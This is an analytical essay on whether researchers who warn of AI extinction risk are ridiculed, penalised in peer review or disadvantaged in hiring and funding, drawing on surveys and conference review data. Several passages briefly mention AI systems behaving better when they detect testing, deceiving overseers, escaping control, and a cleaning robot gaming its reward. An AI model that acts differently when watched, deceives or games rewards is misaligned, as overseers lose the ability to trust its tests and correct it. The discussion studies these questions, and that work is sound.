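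Bengio and Hinton are useful comparisons because their understanding of deep learning is beyond question. Both, along with Yann LeCun, played down the danger when Bostrom's book came out, and both now warn about it. Bengio doesn't seem to have lost standing by changing his position. CBS News (2026), in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, introduced him as one of the "godfathers" of AI.

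Hinton has faced more open criticism. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked his predictions, as Constantin reports. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, said in October 2026 that Hinton had never created a company offering real services to real people. Critics have dismissed Bostrom as a philosopher, Russell as old-fashioned and Hinton as impractical. Different critics made these objections over more than ten years, and each may have been sincere, though the pattern could also mean that people who dislike the conclusion will always find something wrong with whoever draws it. Jordan also disputed Hinton's beliefs that scientists have worked out how the brain does its job and that many copies of a machine could improve exponentially by pooling what they learn.

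LeCun, the third of the deep learning pioneers, still rejects the concern and has been the bluntest about the people who hold it. In 2023 he called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", a remark quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). He has also criticized the people who issue such warnings, calling them "apocalyptic cults", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "deluded", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

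LeCun uses strong language because he thinks the warnings hurt people. In *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he told Axios that extinction fears are "extremely destructive" and that a small proportion of high school students are depressed. He and the AI researcher François Chollet also argue that people who believe disaster is inevitable stop looking for solutions. Amodei can ignore LeCun's insults because he runs a rival company, but a doctoral student who hoped to work at LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, would have more reason to mind them.

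### Younger researchers

People early in their careers have left fewer accounts, perhaps because those who feared the consequences said nothing. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes the same kind of disagreement from the sceptics' side. Soon after building its language model GPT-2, OpenAI invited university and company researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications. Carlini recalls that he went as Google's representative because he wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable.

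Carlini later changed his mind, and now thinks he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons. The model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and the people who said that later tools like it could do harm were correct. The dinner was about misuse and other harms generally, so it is weak evidence of how researchers treated colleagues who worried about extinction. But it shows that a capable researcher could argue against the worriers in those years without any apparent contempt for them.

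Jacob Coxon faced personal attacks in September 2026 after he resigned from Anthropic and warned on television that humanity might not exist in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, describes them as an attempt to assassinate Coxon's character. People lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone also called him an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus considers such end-of-the-world scenarios absurd, so he had no reason to invent attacks on someone who spreads them. But he thought the attackers came from the political right, not from machine learning, and Coxon is not an academic. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens to a famous whistleblower than of how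 a university department would treat a worried student.

### Jordan on "naive" young people

In November 2026 the German edition of The Decoder ran a story about a renowned computer scientist who criticized AI doomers and naive young researchers. The headline, which ai-monitor's *#keepcalm #doomster* (2026) reproduces, does not name him, but he is probably Jordan, who had made both criticisms seven weeks earlier in the French newspaper *Libération*. Jordan, 70, is a professor emeritus at Berkeley and now heads a research chair at Inria, France's national institute for computer science.

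In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), the interviewer asked Jordan whether Coxon's fear reflected a concern he saw every day among young researchers. "Not among researchers," Jordan replied. He attributed it to the young staff of AI companies, many of whom, he said, come from philosophy or the humanities and do no engineering. He called them naive and compared them to people discussing grand ideas in Parisian cafés in the 1920s. In his view, those who resign enjoy feeling virtuous and know they will attract attention, and they give up little because they already have their stock options. He called it all "a grand moralizing performance".

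Here Jordan goes beyond disagreement by attributing naivety, vanity and a certain cynicism to a whole group, which Link and Phelan call stereotyping. The description also fits Coxon badly, since he spent years on a technical team. Jordan is kinder to Bengio, whom he calls "a little different" because Bengio takes action and works directly on safety. Jordan might therefore give a fair hearing to a doctoral student with a technical safety project, but probably not to one who gave up engineering to campaign.

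Jordan said that society sometimes needs to talk about far-fetched things, and that discussing superintelligence behind the scenes, as science fiction, is fine. But he objects to it becoming the dominant discourse, which he thinks harms technology, young people and the mindset of whole countries. A young researcher could easily take this as advice to keep the concern private. That complicates his claim that he does not see the worry among researchers, since they may not be worried or may have decided not to tell him after reading his interviews.

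### Kinds of harm and who confirms them

| Case | Harm | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to Krueger in his early years | Ridicule | Krueger alone for the incidents; Gebru remembers similar laughter in the field |
| The Montreal email thread | None beyond disagreement | Krueger's own message from the time |
| Krueger's conference conversations from about 2016 | Avoidance of the subject | Krueger alone |
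| Dismissal of Russell as old-fashioned | Ridicule, with some loss of authority | Krueger alone |
| Researchers who "feared for their careers" | Lost opportunity, feared rather than reported | Krueger alone, with no names |
| LeCun on "apocalyptic cults" | Ridicule | His words in the press |
| Attacks on Coxon | Ridicule and false claims, apparently from outside the field | Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast |
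| Jordan on young company staff | Ridicule | His published interview |

The evidence is strongest for ridicule, which critics sometimes publish themselves. Nobody in these cases names a job, grant or paper that a researcher lost because of their concern about extinction. Krueger told Mattila that he left the UK's AI Safety Institute partly because he could not keep speaking to the public while he worked there, but governments restrict what their staff may say on many subjects.

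### Why the subject drew hostility

In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 *New Scientist* article, Krueger argued that researchers dismissed the danger mainly for cultural and historical reasons. AI had been through several cycles of hype that came to nothing, and the disappointments had cost the field much of its funding in periods researchers call "AI winters". By 2012, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they managed to replicate human intelligence, and had turned to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. Someone who talked about superhuman machines would have reminded older colleagues of the promises that had embarrassed them.

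Deep learning researchers may have had a further reason to be touchy. In 2009, Krueger heard a professor introduce neural networks and then repeat the conventional wisdom that they didn't work. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had only just proved the doubters wrong when people began asking whether their success might kill everyone. Krueger suspects that they didn't want this question to spoil their success, but he is guessing at their motives. A simpler explanation is that AI was still weak at the time. Krueger himself thought human-level AI was at least a century away until he watched Hinton's online lectures in 2012.

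Most of the famous warnings in 2014 also came from people outside AI research, such as Bostrom, Hawking and Elon Musk. The idea of machines turning on their makers was familiar from films like *The Terminator*, so it was easy to assume that the outsiders had got it there. Krueger thinks researchers were too quick to call these people ignorant, since the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves. He gives the outsiders some credit because he believes AI researchers engaged with the subject only when the publicity forced them to defend their work.

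Machine learning researchers usually settle disputes by running competing methods on the same test, but Krueger notes that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. Colleagues may therefore see a warning about extinction as unscientific even if they have nothing against the person giving it. People who think the risk is real would answer that waiting for a decisive experiment is a bad plan when the experiment could be fatal. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it does not give sceptical colleagues the data they would normally ask for.

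The rift with AI ethics added a moral objection. Krueger says it began around 2016, when more people came to see superintelligence as a distraction from existing problems. He thinks they wrongly assumed that attention to one danger must reduce attention to the other. *AI Risks* (2023) later put the charge more strongly, describing "hype about hypothetical existential risks" as a misguided bet with the future and saying that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people alive today. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, was milder, saying of the extinction debate that "a lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Someone who accepts the stronger charge may see a colleague's interest in extinction as a moral failing, which could damage a working relationship more than a technical disagreement would.

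### Collaboration and co-authorship

If colleagues shun researchers who voice extinction concern, they would probably refuse to write papers with them or avoid citing their work. Krueger's account contains no example of either, and he has co-authored research on how people might gradually lose power to AI. Gebru came closest to describing avoidance when she said she could once keep away from such people, but she did not say that she had turned down a joint project with any of them.

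Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with people in their own field. Shunning would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary academic life. Students publish with their advisers and labmates, and people tend to meet collaborators at workshops on their own subject. The two fields also need different skills. A researcher who examines the internal workings of language models may have little to offer a study of how welfare offices use algorithms. Funders can add to the separation by paying for only one kind of work.

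A gap between safety and ethics researchers doesn't show which group is avoiding the other. Safety researchers might ignore ethics papers they consider political, and ethics researchers might ignore safety papers they consider science fiction. Many safety researchers have no view about extinction, so counting safety researchers' co-authors mixes researchers who are concerned about it with researchers who aren't. There would be stronger evidence of a penalty if a researcher lost collaborators from other fields soon after speaking publicly about extinction and similar colleagues who had kept quiet did not.

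Citations are also hard to interpret. An author may leave out a paper on loss of control because of its reputation, or because it is irrelevant to the experiment. An author who dislikes talk of extinction may also cite a safety paper for its method without mentioning the concern about extinction that motivated it.

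## Whether peer review penalises work on extinction risk

Conference reviewers have to give reasons for a low score, whereas researchers never have to explain why they left a paper out of their references. Conference organisers have also run randomised experiments on peer review. None seems to have tested whether reviewers mark a paper down because it mentions human extinction, but the experiments do show how much an author's name matters and how often two committees disagree about the same paper.

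### Where a penalty could enter

A doctoral student might find that a language model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it, and worry that a more capable system could escape human control by doing the same. The student could open the paper with that worry, or write only that the behaviour makes safety tests unreliable. The experiments would be identical, but a reviewer who finds extinction scenarios absurd might have less patience with a paper that opens with one.

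Double-blind review hides any reputation the student has as a doomer, but not the student's explanation of why the problem matters. Removing that explanation would remove part of what the conference asks reviewers to judge.

A paper's choice of words may also affect its reviews. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research. Nearly all were comfortable talking about an "intelligence explosion", but a postdoc and a PhD student disliked the term. A scientist at a leading AI company defended another term, saying that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good". Academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, so a paper on the subject might get a lower score from a university reviewer who simply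 disagrees with it.

Many conferences let reviewers read titles and abstracts and bid for the papers they want. Reviewers who dislike the subject of extinction risk can leave such papers to people who find it interesting, which would help the author. But if hardly anyone bids for a paper, it may go to reviewers who know little about the subject.

The area chair then has considerable freedom in recommending a decision. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5.5 out of 10, ICLR accepted 70% of those in the five most successful topics and 24% of those in the five least successful. But in 2026, at a score of about 5, the median gap between two topics was 6 percentage points.

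The gaps don't show that area chairs are prejudiced, because reviewers in one field may score more generously than reviewers in another. Topics with low acceptance rates included medical imaging, which isn't associated with the "doomer" label. But an area chair who disliked extinction research could reject a borderline paper without attracting much notice.

### What happens when reviewers know the author

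The best evidence on how authors' names affect reviews comes from WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. In 2017 its organisers gave each paper to four reviewers, two of whom could see who had written it. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that knowing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. These increases would raise a 25% chance of a favourable review to about 35% for a famous author or a top university, and to 41% for a top company.

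Some of the difference may come from which reviewers got which papers, since reviewers who saw names were also more inclined to bid for papers from top institutions. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it does not show how many final decisions would have changed. Still, *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 ICLR submissions and found a similar pattern, with the scores of the most prestigious authors falling after the conference adopted double-blind review in 2018.

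Both studies are about prestige, and neither examined authors' opinions. They suggest that if reviewers learned who wrote a paper, it would probably help Geoffrey Hinton, whatever they think of his warnings, and make no difference to a student they had never heard of. A student known mainly for an essay on extinction might do worse, but nobody has measured that.

Anonymous review fairly often fails to hide names. Tomkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. ICLR (2026) reported a much larger leak during its 2026 review. A malicious user had exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles its reviewing, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion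 followed. The organisers restored the scores from before the authors' replies and gave every paper a new area chair. This undid any score changes made under pressure, but authors now had reason to doubt that anonymity would hold.

### How often chance decides

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. In the first experiment, which *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger repeat, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%.

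In 2021, the second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first had accepted, and would have accepted 14.9% of those that the first had rejected. The overall disagreement rate was only 23% because both committees rejected most papers. In 24 cases, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. An author who heard only from the committee that rejected the paper could easily have concluded that the whole field was against it.

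Cortes and Lawrence traced much of this inconsistency to reviewers' personal opinions. They treated each score as the sum of the quality on which reviewers agree, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. The first part had a variance of 1.28 and the last 1.27, so after correcting for leniency, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

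A dislike of extinction research could appear in either half. If only a few reviewers felt it, it would look like personal opinion, and an author might escape it by drawing different reviewers. If nearly all of them felt it, it would appear in the model as low paper quality, because the reviewers would agree. Cortes and Lawrence warn more generally that consistent decisions are not necessarily correct. They add that some variation may be useful, since it can stop committees from always rejecting the same type of paper.

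Because chance plays such a large part in review, one rejection is very weak evidence of bias. Suppose that a conference would normally accept 25 of every 100 papers on losing control of AI, and that hostile reviewers cut this to 20. Of the 80 rejected papers, 75 would have been rejected anyway, so if all 80 authors blamed hostility, most would be wrong. Reliably detecting even this serious penalty would take roughly a thousand papers in each group being compared.

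Authors also overestimate their chances of acceptance. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the median author gave a paper about a 70% chance, when the real rate was about 26%. Many were therefore bound to be surprised by a rejection and look for an explanation.

Collecting stories from the internet would not solve the problem, because people who post about their reviews are not representative of everyone who submits papers. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) found that 63.0% of the papers people discussed online had been accepted, compared with 21.2% of all submissions to the same conferences. A search of forums would miss most rejected authors, including any who were afraid to complain.

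### Acceptance rates for safety papers

If reviewers disliked safety research in general, conferences might accept a smaller share of it than of other work. ICLR (2026) accepted 27% of all submissions, down from 32% the year before. ICML (2025) also accepted 27%, and NeurIPS accepted 24.5% in the same year, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). There does not seem to be a published rate for safety and alignment papers at any of the three in 2025 or 2026. The closest figures are for neighbouring subjects at ICLR.

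| Year | Neighbouring subject | Accepted | All ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Societal considerations | 30% | 31% |
| 2025 | Reducing hallucinations | 41.0% | 32.2% |
| 2026 | Reducing hallucinations | 28.7% | 28.5% |

The figures for hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) come from Xu and colleagues. They leave out some early withdrawals, so their overall rate is slightly higher than ICLR's. The 2025 figure is based on only 39 papers. The 2024 figures come from *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) and are in tension with Xu and colleagues' analysis, which places a 2024 category for societal topics and fairness among the most disadvantaged. Xu and colleagues caution that the category's unclear definition may be part of the reason.

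*From Replication to Redesign* also tested which of the 2024 submissions a language model would accept by comparing them in pairs. The model would have accepted 51% of the papers on societal considerations, while human reviewers accepted 30%. A tendency in the model to favour practical applications explains this gap better than a human bias against safety does. The gap was similar in robotics, where the model would have accepted 56% of papers and the reviewers accepted 32%, and it was reversed in learning theory, where the model would have accepted only 12% and the reviewers accepted half.

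Conferences have published far more safety research in recent years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. *Whose Safety?* finds that mainstream machine learning and language conferences publish most of the peer-reviewed technical work on safety. ICLR (2025) gave an outstanding paper award to a paper on safety alignment in language models.

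This growth rules out a general refusal to publish safety research, but safety papers could still have a lower acceptance rate, since submissions might have grown faster than acceptances. An acceptance rate for all safety papers would also reveal little about extinction concern, because few of them mention extinction and a penalty for those few could disappear in the average.

Even a separate acceptance rate for papers that mention extinction would be hard to interpret. These papers might have weaker or stronger experiments than others, and their authors might be unusually senior or unusually determined to keep the word in. Researchers who expected hostile reviews might never have submitted. A low rate could therefore reflect poor papers, and a normal rate could hide a penalty that only strong papers overcame.

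### What reviewers object to

ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so anyone can search them for complaints about extinction. NeurIPS is less useful, because it publishes a rejected paper's reviews only if the authors agree, and few do. Xu and colleagues found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers from 2024 but only 268 rejected ones.

No one appears to have published a systematic collection of reviews that object to extinction framing, so it is unclear how common such objections are. Such a collection would need to separate objections to evidence from objections to the topic. A reviewer who writes that an experiment on a small language model cannot support a claim about the end of humanity is objecting to the evidence, and the author can respond with a larger experiment or a more modest claim. An experiment would not answer a reviewer who writes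 that a machine learning conference should not publish science fiction, because that objection is to the topic.

Many comments would be neither clearly fair nor clearly unfair. A reviewer might call the motivation speculative, which is a fair criticism if the paper depends on the speculation, but a poor reason to reject a sound experiment that would be useful without it. A hostile reviewer could also leave extinction unmentioned and criticise the paper for limited novelty, a common complaint about all sorts of papers. Public reviews would therefore show only the objections that reviewers were willing to write down.

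### Recasting the motivation

Authors can avoid the problem by motivating their work in terms that most reviewers already accept. They can present research on keeping control of a powerful system as research on robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. They can also describe a study of AI systems that might deceive their overseers as a study of reliable testing, and turn a fear that someone could use AI to cause a global catastrophe into a section on misuse.

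The best-known example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that helped make the subject respectable. Dario Amodei and five co-authors acknowledged the fear of superintelligent machines, but argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion speculative. They wrote instead about a cleaning robot, which might, for instance, stop looking for mess if it were rewarded whenever it saw none.

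Readers who fear extinction can see the robot as a small version of the system Krueger described to Canadian parliamentarians, with goals that are slightly off, while readers who have never thought about extinction can see a fault that an engineer should fix. Both readings are fair, because the same research could help with both problems. The paper circulated as a preprint, though, so it shows how researchers chose to present their concerns rather than how conference reviewers would have received a blunter version.

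A pilot study suggests that this kind of presentation appeals to the people who write and review conference papers. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, 28 researchers with papers at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR conferences rated introductory readings on AI safety. They preferred technical texts, usually by machine learning researchers, to more philosophical ones. The result is tentative because the sample was so small, and the preference need not involve stigma, since engineers may prefer technical writing on any subject.

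When researchers recast work on extinction risk as ordinary testing, reviewers may never see the reasoning behind it. If a student's paper on a language model leaves out the worry about escape, reviewers cannot assess the argument that a small failure now could lead to a large one later, and readers cannot challenge it. Recasting also makes it harder to detect whether reviewers penalise concern about extinction. A count based on titles and abstracts would classify the student's paper as ordinary work on testing, so its acceptance would not be evidence of how reviewers treat that concern.

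### Position papers and workshops

Authors who want to argue openly about extinction now have more places to do it. ICML published 73 position papers in 2025, and NeurIPS opened its own position paper track that year. NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 papers it considered for the track, about 8%, and attributed the low rate to the nature of position papers and its strategy for the pilot year. A rejection there is therefore even weaker evidence of hostility than one from the main track.

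Workshops, smaller meetings attached to a conference, are usually easier to get into. ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135 valid workshop proposals, because the number of rooms limited how many it could host, and named alignment among the topics. Field and colleagues mention another workshop, on "AI with Recursive Self Improvement", at ICML 2026. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is central to many arguments about losing control, and 20 of the 25 researchers they interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. A workshop on the subject does not necessarily show concern, because some people will attend hoping to make it happen.

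A workshop paper also counts for less than a main-track paper when a student applies for jobs. Some alignment researchers plan to start a journal instead. *An alignment journal* describes paying reviewers and publishing a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could discuss extinction there without justifying the subject, but a hiring committee might give a new specialist journal less weight than NeurIPS.

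## Hiring and funding: penalties and rewards in both directions

A conference committee decides on one paper, but a department that hires an assistant professor may have to work with that person for thirty years. Besides results, its members therefore consider whether the candidate picks good problems, can win grants and will get on with colleagues. A professor who finds talk of extinction absurd may rate a candidate lower on all three for worrying about it.

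### From application to vote

Most applicants for faculty jobs in computer science never meet the department. The advice page csguides' *Miscellaneous* reproduces these figures from the University of Michigan, which cover teaching as well as tenure-track posts:

| Academic year | Applications | Interviews | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 442 | 44 | 27 |
| 2023–24 | 591 | 38 | 15 |

A committee usually draws up the shortlist. Welsh (2012), in *How to get a faculty job, Part 1b*, describes the process from his time on Harvard's committee in 2008. Members meet several times over a month or more, rank the applicants and try to agree on whom to interview. Publications matter most, but members also consider fit, meaning whether the candidate does the kind of research the department wants and would find collaborators there. Fit can count against candidates for reasons unrelated to their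 opinions. Welsh believes a couple of departments didn't interview him because they had recently hired graduates of his research group.

Welsh calls recommendation letters key, and they cover a candidate's personality and "research taste" as well as technical ability. An adviser who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction could write that a student has poor taste in problems, and the committee might never learn which problems the adviser meant.

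Shortlisted candidates then visit. Princeton's computer science department interviews 10 to 20 of its hundreds of applicants, according to The Daily Princetonian. Each gives a research talk and spends a day or more meeting professors and graduate students, any of whom could ask what the candidate thinks about the future of AI. The faculty then discuss the candidates and vote. Unlike blind reviewers, they have read letters about each candidate and may have searched for them online.

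University of Washington HCDE's *Faculty Search Voting & Ranking Approach* (2024) gives one department's rules for the last stage of hiring. Staff, students and professors can fill in a survey after each candidate's visit. The faculty then meet in closed session, discuss the candidate against the search criteria, and vote on whether the person is hireable. They rank the hireable candidates, but the chair does not have to follow the ranking. Agreed criteria should make it harder to mark someone down for an irrelevant opinion. They help less when the opinion shapes the candidate's research plans, because the faculty have to judge those plans.

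### One objection among ten

Strong objections to a candidate's views on extinction could still matter in hiring even if they are rare. If a committee has ten members, each with an independent 5% chance of objecting strongly, the chance of at least one such objection is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). These numbers are invented, and the true rate of objection could be much higher or lower.

The effect of an objection depends on how the committee decides. If it needs a consensus, one determined member can block the candidate. If it decides by majority vote, six of the ten would have to object, and the chance of that is about three in a million. Real searches probably fall between the two. A member who cares strongly can often sway colleagues who have no strong preference, especially when several other candidates are just as good.

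Committee members' opinions are also not independent, since they work in the same building and talk to each other. If all ten members always agreed, the chance of any objection would fall to 5%, but any objection would then come from all of them.

The same arithmetic can work in a candidate's favour. If each member had a 5% chance of being delighted that someone was working on extinction risk, the chance of at least one enthusiast would be 40%, and according to csguides, an inside champion can be a great boost. Such people may not be rare. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though people can want that for reasons other than extinction risk. These colleagues might instead object to a candidate who had publicly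 mocked "doomers".

### Claims of lost posts and grants

To document that they lost a job because of their views, a candidate would need evidence of the committee's reasons, such as an email from a member or a letter that cited those views. Few candidates get such evidence. Welsh says most unsuccessful applicants receive a polite note about the large number of qualified candidates, or hear nothing. The Washington rules forbid telling candidates how the faculty voted, and the Princeton committee that reviews departments' choices keeps its deliberations confidential. So there could be very few documented cases even if the penalty were common.

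Public claims are mostly general. Neither Krueger's testimony in Canada nor *Diary of a Doomer*, his account of his early years in the field, identifies a lost post or grant.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of arguments against worrying about AI, includes the suggestion that discussing AI risk could lose AI research its funding, invite regulation and even bring on another AI winter. The suggestion is about funding for the whole field, and it comes with no example of a researcher whose grant application failed. But a professor who believed it might see researchers who speak out about AI risk as a threat to everyone's grants, and might oppose hiring one even without thinking their research was bad.

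A weak job market can easily look like a penalty for being a "doomer". At Michigan, offers fell from 6% of applications to under 3% in one year. In *My Experience Applying for an ECE Faculty Position in the 2026–27 Cycle*, Gao reports that many electrical and computer engineering departments, including those at Duke and Cornell, advertised no openings, which he attributes to funding cuts. Gao is an MIT doctoral student who works on design tools for electronics and photonics, so his difficulties had nothing to do with views on extinction from AI. A student worried about extinction who applied that year and got no interviews would have had much the same experience.

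### Concerned academics who hold good posts

Krueger is the best counterexample to the claim that departments won't hire people who openly fear extinction. As a master's student he had argued about extinction risk with his whole research group, and Cambridge later made him an assistant professor. While there, he wrote in a Future of Life Institute profile that the primary goal of his work was "to increase AI existential safety". He then moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, whose website says his work "focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction" from AI. By January 2026 he was also running Evitable, his campaigning organisation, according to the author note in his *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026).

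Two leading universities therefore hired Krueger when his views were easy to find, which rules out a blanket ban. But both were unusually promising places for him, because Cambridge has a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Bengio, who founded Mila, had come to share much of his concern. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists his work on interpretability, robustness and how AI systems learn, so a committee could have hired him for his technical research and tolerated his views. He is still an assistant professor, usually the rank before tenure, so his career so far is little evidence about promotion.

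Russell, Bengio and Hinton were all eminent before they began warning about extinction. Their careers show that a celebrated scientist can speak out and remain celebrated, but not how a search committee will react to an early-career candidate who does the same.

In *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023), Gabriel Mukobi, who had helped organise a safety group at Stanford, complained that his university lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty members researched alignment. Berkeley was evidently willing to employ alignment researchers. But a professor can study alignment without expecting extinction, and Mukobi did not say how many of the Berkeley faculty members expected it.

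Any list of successful people also suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by those who came through it. Suppose 100 openly concerned researchers apply for faculty jobs, and ten would normally succeed. If hostile committees cut that to five, an observer who looks for concerned professors will find five good careers. The five who lost out will be working at companies or on something else, and the observer will have no reason to look for them.

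A proper estimate would require the number of openly concerned people who applied, which was probably small in Krueger's early years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) said that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed extinction-level risk from AI at length. If only a few dozen such people were looking for academic jobs, even a handful of successes would be a respectable rate. But the lack of such writing could also mean that others had the concern and kept it out of their papers.

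### Money for safety work

Researchers who work on AI safety can now get money that their colleagues in other subjects cannot. The best-known philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), gave $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also invites people to found new safety organisations. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

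Governments and companies also pay for safety research. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service.

Awards to students can be much smaller. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* provides $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but does not cover tuition or living costs. A student with this fellowship can travel to a safety workshop without asking an adviser to pay, but still depends on the department or another funder for a salary. The fellowship therefore offers little protection from an adviser who dislikes the subject.

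Jobs outside universities probably do more to offset any academic penalty. *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring* describes a team that "aims to reduce existential risks from AI systems" and had several openings. The Anchorage Daily News reported that by 2023 campus safety clubs were helping students find work at AI start-ups and nonprofits. A doctoral student could lose a professor's respect and still end up with a better-paid job than the professor's. But such a job is a poor substitute for an academic career if the student wants to teach or to study a question that no company cares about.

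Most of these funders pay for safety research without requiring applicants to believe that AI poses an extinction risk. But an applicant who thinks a funder is worried has a reason to sound worried too. A researcher could then exaggerate their concern in a grant proposal and play it down in a faculty interview, and neither would reliably show what they think.

The rewards could also shrink quickly. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since done so, but suspects that the main safety funders have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter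 thought the chance was probably above 10%. After such a fall, researchers who had built careers on this money would need ordinary academic jobs, and would have to apply with whatever reputation they had acquired.

### Effective altruism and FTX

Much of the philanthropic money comes from people associated with effective altruism, so accepting it may carry its own stigma. The clearest example is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which found that half of them put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected bias, partly because AI Impacts had taken money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism.

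Critics also objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Changing the questions can address both complaints.

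Katja Grace, who led the survey, could do little about the complaint that she and her colleagues were effective altruists. She said it was "probably hard to head off," though she supposed she could denounce the movement. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. If critics discounted her results without considering this, they were judging her by her associates.

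It is fair to ask who paid for a survey, as it is for a drug trial, because a funder that worries about extinction may prefer questions that produce worrying answers. The same suspicion would be harder to defend if applied to a mathematical proof that the funder had supported.

Effective altruism's reputation suffered most in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. A student who had accepted a grant from his foundation had done nothing wrong, but listing it on a CV could have become embarrassing.

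It is less clear whether academics treated the movement's grantees worse after FTX collapsed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and journalist who studies the movement, told *Scientific American* that its reputation was deteriorating and that "backlash is coming". But she was talking about its influence on AI policy and its focus on extinction, and the article does not mention FTX. Many academics already disliked the movement for its ideas, so isolating the effect of the collapse would require comparing how they treated its grantees before and after.

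### Penalties against critics

Critics of research on extinction risk also say that voicing their criticism can harm a career. The fullest account comes from Cremer and Kemp, two scholars inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they called the study of global catastrophes vital but argued that existing methods were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They objected in particular to what they called a techno-utopian approach, whose moral assumptions many people do not share.

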